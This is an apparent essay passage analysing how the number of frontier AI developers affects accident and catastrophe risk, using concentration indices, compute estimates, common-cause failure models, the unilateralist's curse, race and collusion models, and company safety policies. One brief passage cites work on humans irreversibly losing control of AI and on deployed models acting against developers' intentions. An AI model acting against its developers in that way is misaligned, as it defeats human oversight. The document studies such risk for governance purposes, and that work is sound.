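H equals 1 when one developer has the entire share and 1/N when N developers have equal shares. Its inverse, 1/H, is called the effective number because it is the number of equal-sized developers that would produce the same H.

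Take six developers with shares of 40, 30, 15, 5, 5 and 5 per cent:

H = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.0225 + 3 × 0.0025 = 0.28

The effective number is 1/0.28, or about 3.6. The three smallest developers make up half of N but add almost nothing to H.

A merger raises H by twice the product of the two developers' shares. If the developers with 30 and 15 per cent merged, H would rise by 0.09, to 0.37, and the effective number would fall to 2.7. If two of the smallest merged, H would rise by only 0.005. Either merger would reduce N from six to five.

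To apply the index to real developers, an analyst must choose a quantity in which to measure their shares, such as compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five leading developers used in December 2025, measured in H100-chip equivalents: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for xAI. Taking the five as the whole market gives an H of 0.22 and an effective number of 4.5, so they are fairly evenly matched in compute. The estimates are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

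The effective number depends heavily on how the market is defined, so it means little unless the analyst also states the market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, of which the five developers used about 38 per cent. If the market is all of that compute, and many small users shared the rest, H would be about 0.03 and the effective number about 31. The narrower market is better for studying frontier training, since most of those other users are not training frontier models.

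### Who holds the compute

AI developers often use chips owned by other companies, and ownership of those chips is becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned more than 70 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about a quarter at the end of 2025.

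Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent. That figure excludes smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch has found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled through Malaysia, but doubts that smuggling could close much of the gap with the American companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Together, the two developers probably accounted for 15 to 20 per cent of the world's compute in use at the end of 2025. In Epoch's illustration, if they began with 20 per cent and their compute kept growing a third faster than the world total, their share would reach 40 per cent in two and a half years.

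### Whether rising costs are thinning the field

The cost of staying at the frontier is rising. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as the year before. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the large cloud companies were on course to invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

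xAI, one of the leading developers, has agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, roughly half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025. But xAI was also planning a large expansion of Colossus 2, so the deal does not mean it is giving up frontier development.

Yet companies with far less money have stayed close behind the leaders. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, but several still release models less than a year behind. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below even the EU's threshold. Rising costs seem to be reducing the number of companies that can lead, but not yet the number that can follow within about six months. This could change if later advances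 depend on compute that the followers cannot buy.

### How a count can mislead

Public counts leave out models that companies have never revealed. They also leave out most of the work inside a developer. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If accidents can happen during development, two developers that each release one model a year may pose very different risks.

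Some developers may be near the frontier only because they train their models on the outputs of more advanced ones. This practice, called distillation, is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the uneven results of Moonshot's latest model. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 beat every earlier open-weight model at cyberattacks but fell well short of the leading American models. If distillation is common, stopping the leaders would also slow the followers, and counting every developer near the frontier would overstate the number of independent ones.

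Shared suppliers also make developers less independent. Google and xAI both compete with Anthropic and rent it chips. A supplier could cut off a rival, and a fault in a shared cloud or chip could affect several developers at once. Counting chip owners instead of developers would treat OpenAI and Anthropic as customers and give a shorter, rather different list.

A merger doesn't always reduce N, which can also fall for other reasons. SpaceX's purchase of xAI left N unchanged because SpaceX had no near-frontier model of its own. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff without buying the company. Inflection no longer competes at the frontier, but it is still among the 13 because its old models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP.

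Finally, a training run can be spread over many smaller data centres, so someone who looks for developers by looking for huge data centres could miss it or count it several times. A run could also have many contributors and no obvious developer. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect coordinated the training of a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using computers that volunteers and companies supplied on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, that took 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the EU's threshold, so runs of this kind were still far too small to affect any of the counts.

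## Accidents when each developer adds its own risk

Suppose that every developer near the frontier has the same chance, p, of causing a mass-casualty accident in a given year, and that one developer's accidents have no connection with another's. Each developer gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. All N of them do so with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one accident is:

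P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each developer's chance of causing an incident, p, is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one incident, P, is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent, with five developers and 14.0 per cent with 15. Nobody knows the true value of p, so 1 per cent is only an illustration. Tripling the number of developers nearly triples the risk as long as p is small.

This arithmetic underlies the claim that each new developer adds another chance of disaster. It assumes that new developers are as dangerous as existing ones, that they add risky activity rather than take it over from others, and that their failures are unrelated. It also assumes that a new competitor doesn't make anyone more or less careful, so it leaves out racing.

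### Unequal developers

If developers have different chances of an accident, P is one minus the product of their chances of avoiding one. Take one careless developer with a 10 per cent chance of an accident each year, and four careful ones with 0.5 per cent each:

P = 1 − 0.90 × 0.995⁴ = 11.8 per cent

Adding ten more careful developers raises P to 16.1 per cent. Removing the careless one from the original five lowers it to 2.0 per cent. The careless developer adds as much hazard as 21 careful ones, so P depends more on which developers are included than on how many. Fifteen careful developers, at 7.2 per cent, would be safer than the original five.

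N can still predict risk when nobody can tell which developers are careless. Suppose that one new developer in ten is careless, and that careless and careful developers have the same 10 and 0.5 per cent chances, respectively, as before. The chance of including at least one careless developer is then 41 per cent for a group of five and 79 per cent for a group of 15. Averaged over all possible groups, P is 7.0 per cent for five developers and 19.7 per cent for 15. A regulator that could identify the careless developers would reduce risk much more by acting against them than by limiting N, but identifying them requires a reliable way to measure differences in safety.

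### When the total amount of activity is fixed

Accidents may depend on exposure, meaning the amount of risky activity, such as the number of training runs or the hours that AI agents spend working. Suppose that the world has enough chips for 100 large training runs a year, and that each run has a 0.05 per cent chance of causing a mass-casualty accident. Five developers could do 20 runs each, or 20 developers could do five each. Either way:

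P = 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ = 4.9 per cent

The formula no longer contains N. The number of developers would still affect the risk if new ones brought in money and chips that nobody would otherwise have used for AI, because total exposure would then rise.

Some risks probably grow with the number of developers even if total activity stays the same, because each new organisation has to build its own safety systems and train its own staff. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes a similar distinction about protection against theft: the number of security systems grows with the number of projects, but the number of people and buildings grows with the projects' total size. A big enough single project could therefore be harder to protect than several.

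A simple way to combine the two kinds of risk is h = aN + bE, where h is the total hazard, N is the number of developers, a is the hazard each developer adds by existing, E is total exposure and b is the hazard per unit of exposure. If a is 0.2 per cent a year and bE stays at 4 per cent, tripling the number of developers from five to 15 raises h from 5 to 7 per cent, an increase of only 40 per cent.

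*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which is about humans irreversibly losing control of AI, also separates two sources of danger. The first is that a model in use has more chances to act against its developer's intentions the longer people use it. The second, "step hazard", comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far the frontier moves, not how fast.

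If five developers each reach the same new level of capability, it is unclear whether the world has taken the accident risk once or five times. Later developers add little risk if the danger comes from properties that all models at that level have and the first developer shares what it learns. But if each model has its own unpredictable flaws, every developer takes the risk again. Companies keep much of their training secret, so I expect later developers to repeat a good part of the risk.

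### Failures with a shared cause

Accidents at different developers may also share a cause. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, attribute common-cause failures to a shared cause and a "coupling mechanism" that exposes several components to it. With AI, the shared cause might be a flaw in a popular safety technique, and the coupling mechanism would be several developers' reliance on that technique.

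Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model to estimate the effect. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes how it splits a component's failure rate into a share β from common causes and a share 1 − β from independent ones. In the simplest version, a common cause makes every component fail at once. If λ is each developer's yearly hazard, the hazard of an accident anywhere is:

h = βλ + N(1 − β)λ

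The common-cause part, βλ, appears only once because all the developers fail in the same event. If each developer on its own still has a 1 per cent chance of an accident in a year, the model gives these results:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance of any accident, 5 developers | Chance of any accident, 15 developers | Chance of a common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 14.0% | 0% |
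| 0.5 | 3.0% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.4% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Engineers usually worry about common causes because they can disable a system and its backup together. If a plant has two pumps and needs only one, it stops working only when both fail. With a 1 per cent chance of failure each, two independent pumps fail together once in 10,000 times, but a β of 0.1 makes this about 11 times as likely. With AI, one developer's failure may be enough for a disaster, so when failures coincide, disasters are less frequent but each involves more developers. The expected number of failures stays at Nλ whatever β is, so a high β could reduce the number of accidents without reducing casualties.

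Nobody has measured β for AI developers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a theoretical comparison of techniques for preventing AI harm, tentatively concludes that many of them can fail under the same conditions, though this varies by technique. Developers that use the same technique presumably share even more weaknesses. But Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* defines common cause failures as happening within a specified time of one another. If a flaw causes an accident at one company months before it would cause one at another, the second company may be able to fix it in time.

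An estimate of the total risk doesn't show how much of it has a common cause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses an illustrative scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies advance at full speed for 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If each company added an equal and independent risk, that risk would be 37 per cent, and going from three companies to one would halve the total. The risk would stay at 75 per cent with one company if it all came from a single common cause.

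Developers can also help one another by sharing safety discoveries. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of finding a method that prevents all accidents, and gives the method to everyone before the year's risky work begins. If p is otherwise 1 per cent, the chance of an accident is 2.9 per cent with either five developers or 15, because the larger group's better chance of finding the method offsets its added risk. If the method only halves each developer's risk, the chance of an accident is 3.9 per cent with five developers and 8.6 per cent with 15. Having more developers can therefore reduce the risk in principle, but only if a discovery is very effective and companies share it with their competitors.

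### The unilateralist's curse

Some accidents would begin with a deliberate decision, such as releasing a model, made by people who think it will do good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why such mistakes become more likely as more people can act alone. In one of their examples, 20 countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the most optimistic country thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, which affects everyone.

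In their model, N agents consider an initiative whose true value to the world is V\*. None of them knows V\*, so each makes an estimate equal to V\* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, and F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. If V\* is negative, the probability that a given agent wrongly goes ahead is p = 1 − F(−V\*), and the probability that at least one does so is:

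P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V\*)^N

The formula is the same as for independent accidents, except that p is now the chance of a misjudgement. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If V\* is −1, a single agent goes ahead 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four agents, 58 per cent with five and 93 per cent with 15, even if none of them is selfish or biased.

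If V\* is −3, the chance is 2 per cent even with 15 agents. The curse matters most when the harm is small compared with the uncertainty about it. This could be true of a model that would probably be useful but has a small, disputed chance of causing a catastrophe.

The same problem arises when any one agent can block something good, as with vetoes in the UN Security Council. One developer could likewise ruin a joint pause in AI development by carrying on. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that if more actors can develop frontier AI, a pause becomes harder to coordinate and the risk of losing control of AI rises.

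### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity": people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to offset the curse. They suggest three ways to achieve this:

- The agents share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This can be slow, they may still disagree, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous step.
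- Each agent asks what the initiative is probably worth if everyone else's estimate is lower. Sensible bidders at an auction do something similar, because the winner is often the person who has overestimated the value most.
- The agents keep their own opinions but let the group decide, for example by following existing laws or holding a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each acts only if it thinks a majority would approve.

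For the auction-style approach, Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an agent's estimate of an initiative's value should be before the agent acts. They assume that true values also follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. With four agents, using this threshold cuts the chance that someone undertakes an initiative worth −1 from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent. An initiative worth +1 would still go ahead 94 per cent of the time.

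Group decisions have worked in at least one dangerous field. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced safety guidelines in February 1975.

The curse is also weaker if the agents reason strategically. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, points out that an agent's decision changes the outcome only if everyone else holds back. If they have held back because they think the initiative is harmful, the agent should probably do the same. But if everyone always holds back because others have, their inaction isn't evidence of what they think. In equilibrium, agents with a favourable impression of the initiative act only some of the time.

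In the essay's example, there are 15 agents whose impressions are each right 75 per cent of the time, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. An agent with a favourable impression should then act about 15 per cent of the time. If all the agents do this, a harmful initiative goes ahead 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if everyone simply follows their own impression. A majority vote would reduce this to less than 2 per cent, so coordination works much better than strategic reasoning by each agent alone.

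Another objection is that people who defied the majority have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, and concede that their principle might not have improved history overall. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds examples such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who promoted handwashing, and argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. But handwashing would have done little harm if Semmelweis had been wrong, so his case is a weak argument for letting one company take a step that could kill thousands of people.

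Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks existing institutions often solve the problem. For instance, a researcher can safely propose a doubtful drug candidate because years of testing follow. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he says future AI fits all three. California, New York and the EU have since passed AI laws, so AI is more regulated than it was in 2016.

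### Decisions to train or release a model

Publishing a model's weights fits the theory well because one release is enough, other developers can't prevent it, and nobody can recall the copies. *Democratising AI* (2023) discusses the decision of Stability AI, a developer of image generators, to open-source its models. Its head, Emad Mostaque, defended the decision as a way to spread control over AI. That defence doesn't settle whether one company should make such a decision for everyone.

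The model fits training less well because it assumes that a second agent taking the same step adds no further harm, whereas a second dangerous training run can cause its own accident. The formula for independent accidents describes that risk better. The theory also assumes that everyone acts for the common good, but AI companies have additional reasons to go ahead, since they earn money from their models and may fear that a rival will release one first.

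The assumption of independent errors is doubtful for either kind of decision. AI researchers read many of the same papers, run similar tests and move between companies, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Suppose half the variance in the errors is common to all developers. If V\* is still −1, the chance that somebody goes ahead is 41 per cent with five developers and 61 per cent with 15, compared with 58 and 93 per cent if errors are independent. If all developers made the same error, the chance would be 16 per cent for any number of developers.

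Shared errors also make voting less useful. With independent errors, a majority of a large enough group would almost never approve an initiative worth −1. If half the error variance is shared, a majority would approve it about 8 per cent of the time however large the group became, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most voters have made. An outside assessor with different evidence could be more useful than another developer's vote.

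## How rivalry changes the care developers take

The 14.0 per cent chance of an accident among 15 developers depends on each one's own chance staying at 1 per cent a year, and competition could change how careful they are. If more rivals made every developer hurry, raising its own chance to 1.5 per cent, the chance of an accident somewhere would be 20.3 per cent. If more rivals made every developer more careful, lowering its own chance to 0.5 per cent, the chance of an accident somewhere would be 7.2 per cent. Economists and political scientists have built models that produce both effects.

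### The basic race model

Armstrong and colleagues described a race that most later models cite. It works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. What the losers chose no longer matters.
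5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

Enmity, e, ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in capability if μ is 1, but only a sixth of that gap if μ is 6.

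The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, there are two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so it gains εse/μ.
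- If it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. It loses ε/n.

The team stops cutting its safety when the gain equals the loss:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 0 per cent for two teams, 33 per cent for three and 60 per cent for five. Adding teams doesn't change what each team gains by cutting corners, but it makes each team less likely to win, and a team's own carelessness harms it only if it wins.

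If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and it needs only enough speed to hold off the second. Its safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead. The average lead is μ/(n + 1), so the leader becomes less careful as more teams join. When μ is at least e, the risk is:

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)μ^n)

Extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability c then chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. Weak teams take risks because they have little chance otherwise, and strong teams take none. The table gives the risk of disaster with an enmity of 0.5:

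| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

When μ is 6 and teams know only their own capability, the risk of disaster falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. Each team is less careful in the larger race, taking some risk if its capability is below 3, compared with 1.5 when there are two teams. But the most capable team wins, so a disaster can happen only if every team is below the threshold. The chance of this is (3/6)⁵, or 3.1 per cent, with five teams and (1.5/6)², or 6.3 per cent, with two. When every team is below the threshold, the winner causes a disaster one time in six with five teams and one time in three with two.

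AI companies today know a good deal about each other's released models but much less about those still in development, so they fall somewhere between the last two rows. Whether an extra developer raises the risk in this model therefore depends on how secret the developers' work is and how much a company can gain by skipping precautions.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a draft paper, describes two of the model's assumptions as extreme. The first is that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In the paper's own model, which has two competitors, luck also affects who wins. Knowing a rival's capability then often makes the race safer, because competitors that find they are far apart have less reason to cut corners. The second assumption is that only the winner can cause harm. If the loser's AI is dangerous too, the risk is higher,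 partly because the loser is usually less careful and partly because each competitor relies on the other's precautions. This seems closer to the present, when several companies have powerful models in use at once.

### Why other models disagree about the number of rivals

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

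The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the race is so unsafe that a firm should expect achieving AGI to leave it worse off rather than better off. All the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by her university, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When the number of firms is below the same critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra on safety, but above that number it increases the danger. A limit on chips could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry and increase it in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and also supporting those that remain.

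This result about fragmentation depends on a fixed pool of resources. New AI developers often bring their own investors, so an additional developer could increase spending on safety as well as on speed.

An earlier model by one of the three economists has almost the opposite result. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) assumes that every competitor ends up with a working technology and chooses how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve its owner's chance of winning a prize. The probability of a catastrophe, which would harm everyone, depends only on the loosest restrictions any competitor chooses.

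A competitor that is stricter than the others gains nothing in safety and is less likely to win. All the competitors therefore end up with the same restrictions, and how loose these are depends on whoever wants the prize most. If v is the value of the prize to that competitor, measured against a loss of 1 from a catastrophe, the pull towards loosening the restrictions further is:

α(N − 1)v / (N(N + v))

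Here α measures how strongly a technical advantage affects who wins. If v is 0.1, the pull is 0.024α with two competitors and 0.016α with five. Two competitors are more dangerous than five in this case because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest with many competitors. If v is 10, the pull instead rises from 0.42α with two competitors to 0.53α with five, because each of the five has a smaller chance of the prize and so has less to lose if a catastrophe destroys it.

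Two competitors are the worst case whenever developers value winning less than avoiding the catastrophe. This condition probably holds for a company that believes AI could kill everyone, including its own staff, but it does not hold for one that expects an accident to kill a hundred strangers and cost it a fine. The number of developers could therefore affect the risk of extinction differently from the risk of accidents with just over 50 casualties. In either case, a lone developer would be more careful than any group of competitors, because it has nobody to beat.

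Competition can also encourage care when a company pays for its own accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models businesses that buy access to one AI model and compete to sell products built on it. Accidents such as bad legal advice from a chatbot raise a business's costs, and a business with higher costs loses sales to its rivals. So the businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profits. The supplier of the model may invest too little, since it doesn't receive all the benefits. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, where most of the harm falls on people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

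### A race with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how fast developers would go in one illustrative scenario. The scenario runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer spends 5 per cent of its compute on safety and chooses how to divide the rest between research and customers. Going slower leaves more time for safety research to catch up.

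Let V be the reduction in the total hazard if all N developers take a month longer. If only one of them does so, the hazard falls by just V/N, because the others carry on. That developer pays two costs:

- It receives its profits a month later, which costs it r.
- It becomes less likely to win the prize of market leadership, which costs it κ(N − 1)w/N. Here κ measures how much a month's lead affects the odds, and w is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain.

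It accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as the sum of these costs. Multiplying by N gives the hurdle that V must reach:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)w

With three developers, r is 0.25 per cent a month, κ is 7.5 per cent a month and w is one half, so the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. A rule that delayed every developer equally would leave the odds unchanged and reduce the hazard by the full V. The developers would accept it even if V were only 0.25 per cent.

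| Developers | Hurdle per month | Share of compute for research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Five, racing | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

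The risk stops rising at four developers because they already put everything except the 5 per cent for safety into research. The 75 per cent risk for three developers is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and the paper sets κ so that three developers choose the 50 per cent research share assumed for full speed. If the scenario's chance of catastrophe were 25 per cent, a common rule would lower the risk by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

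The calculation also assumes that total hazard at a given speed is the same however many developers there are. The increase from 53 to 81 per cent therefore comes entirely from haste, and the additional chances of an accident that new organisations bring are not part of it. In an alternative version, each developer brings a fixed hazard of its own, equal to a third of the total for three. The hurdle becomes:

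V ≥ 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)w

With the paper's numbers, this gives 7.5 per cent a month for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. After the third, each new developer makes the others slightly less hasty, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what the industry stands to gain. Total risk still rises with every developer from the first to the fifth, because each adds its own hazard. In this version, the main argument against having more developers is the extra accidents rather than racing.

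If every developer published all its capability findings immediately, developers would slow to the pace of the common rule. None could get ahead of the others, so none would be rewarded for speed. Each developer's research would also advance all of them equally, so each would have to weigh the full increase in hazard against the full time saved. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research secret, and a foreign competitor could use the findings without sharing its own. The calculation also leaves out the risk that someone would use published findings to do harm.

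### When two companies slow down without an agreement

Rivals that watch each other may hold back because each expects the other to respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each change their speed at any time, from 0 to 1. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed, g, less than 1. A disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β.

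What happens depends on the hazard, λ, averaged in a way that reflects how much the firms would lose by racing:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms race. Each would do better by racing than by staying level with safety knowledge, whatever the other did.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, the firms may either race or stay at the safe pace. Both prefer the safe pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.
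- If λ is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

For example, if g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. A high risk can therefore prevent endless racing because the firms don't want to be destroyed. But this only works if they recognise the danger, and AI companies disagree about how large it is. The disaster must also hurt the firms themselves. The prospect of a mass-casualty incident that left a company in business would restrain that company much less.

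The safe pace is harder to maintain when firms hide their progress. If a rival sees a firm's new models only after a delay, the firm can build a lead before the rival reacts. In the middle range of risk, there is usually a maximum delay beyond which firms cannot maintain the safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm that stops can never start again. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, neither may ever stop, in which case a disaster is certain eventually. If the firms also doubt each other's rationality enough, this is the only possible outcome.

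None of these models uses data to estimate how the number of developers affects safety. Nobody has measured enmity between AI companies, how much a month's lead improves a company's chance of winning the race, or how much longer a company would test its AI systems if it had one rival fewer. Without those measurements, we know which conditions matter in the models but not which of them hold in practice. A researcher could start by recording how long each developer tests its systems before release and whether that time shrinks when a competitor is about to launch.

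### Whether a few companies can agree more easily than many

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh recount that he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

Economists usually study this problem with companies that would all profit from keeping prices high. Suppose that N companies share one unit of profit equally in each period while they keep to an agreement. A company that cheats takes the whole unit once, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. If δ is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period, keeping the agreement is worthwhile when:

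(1/N) / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, so δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

This discount factor, δ, must be at least 0.5 for two companies and 0.8 for five. With more companies, each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by cheating.

A period lasts as long as it takes to discover that somebody has cheated. If companies value next year's profits at 90 per cent of this year's and detection takes a year, δ is 0.9 and an agreement among up to ten companies can hold. If detection takes five years, δ falls to 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and an agreement can hold between at most two. Better monitoring can therefore make an agreement easier to sustain, as having fewer developers does.

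The condition also assumes that there will always be another period. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance each year that one company gains a permanent lead and the others can no longer punish it. If detection takes a year, δ falls from 0.9 to 0.63, which again is enough for only two companies. This is a serious problem for AI, because companies have the most reason to break an agreement if they think the race is nearly over.

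The number of competitors has a similar effect in experiments with human sellers. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler put people in laboratory markets with two, three, four or five sellers, who repeatedly chose how much to produce. Pairs sometimes held back production to keep prices high. Groups of three mostly produced about as much as theory predicts for sellers who each pursue their own interests. Groups of four and five never held back together, and some produced even more than the theory predicts.

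When sellers in the experiments held back from competing, customers lost out, but similar restraint in an AI race could protect everyone. The results suggest that going from two developers to four would affect restraint much more than going from ten to twelve. However, the sellers risked only small sums and could not negotiate or inspect one another, whereas AI companies could do both if competition law allowed it.

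A company might also slow down first and hope that others follow. Dziuda and her co-authors expect rivals to slow down too if the commitment is credible. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals follow a small slowdown only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the value of each developer's other business, where N is the number of developers. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. With two developers, any prize is enough. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times the value of the other business, and with five, more than 15 times.

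A large slowdown by one developer lowers the risk more, but still not by much. In the three-developer scenario, if one developer cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

Having many firms is less of an obstacle when they can see what the others are doing. Fudenberg and Koh note that their result for firms that see each other stop extends to any number of firms, because each can count on the rest to notice and follow if it stops. Without that visibility, a firm has to trust all its rivals at once. If it thinks each has an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping a promise, it can be 90 per cent confident that a single rival will keep it, but only 66 per cent confident that four rivals all will.

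### What AI companies have done

Some developers have said in their safety policies that they might change their safeguards in response to competitors. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones, and promised to announce any such change. In an earlier version of its equivalent policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without them, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. Polborn describes the same incentive, arguing that if the least careful developer determines the risk, a stricter one puts itself at a disadvantage without reducing that risk.

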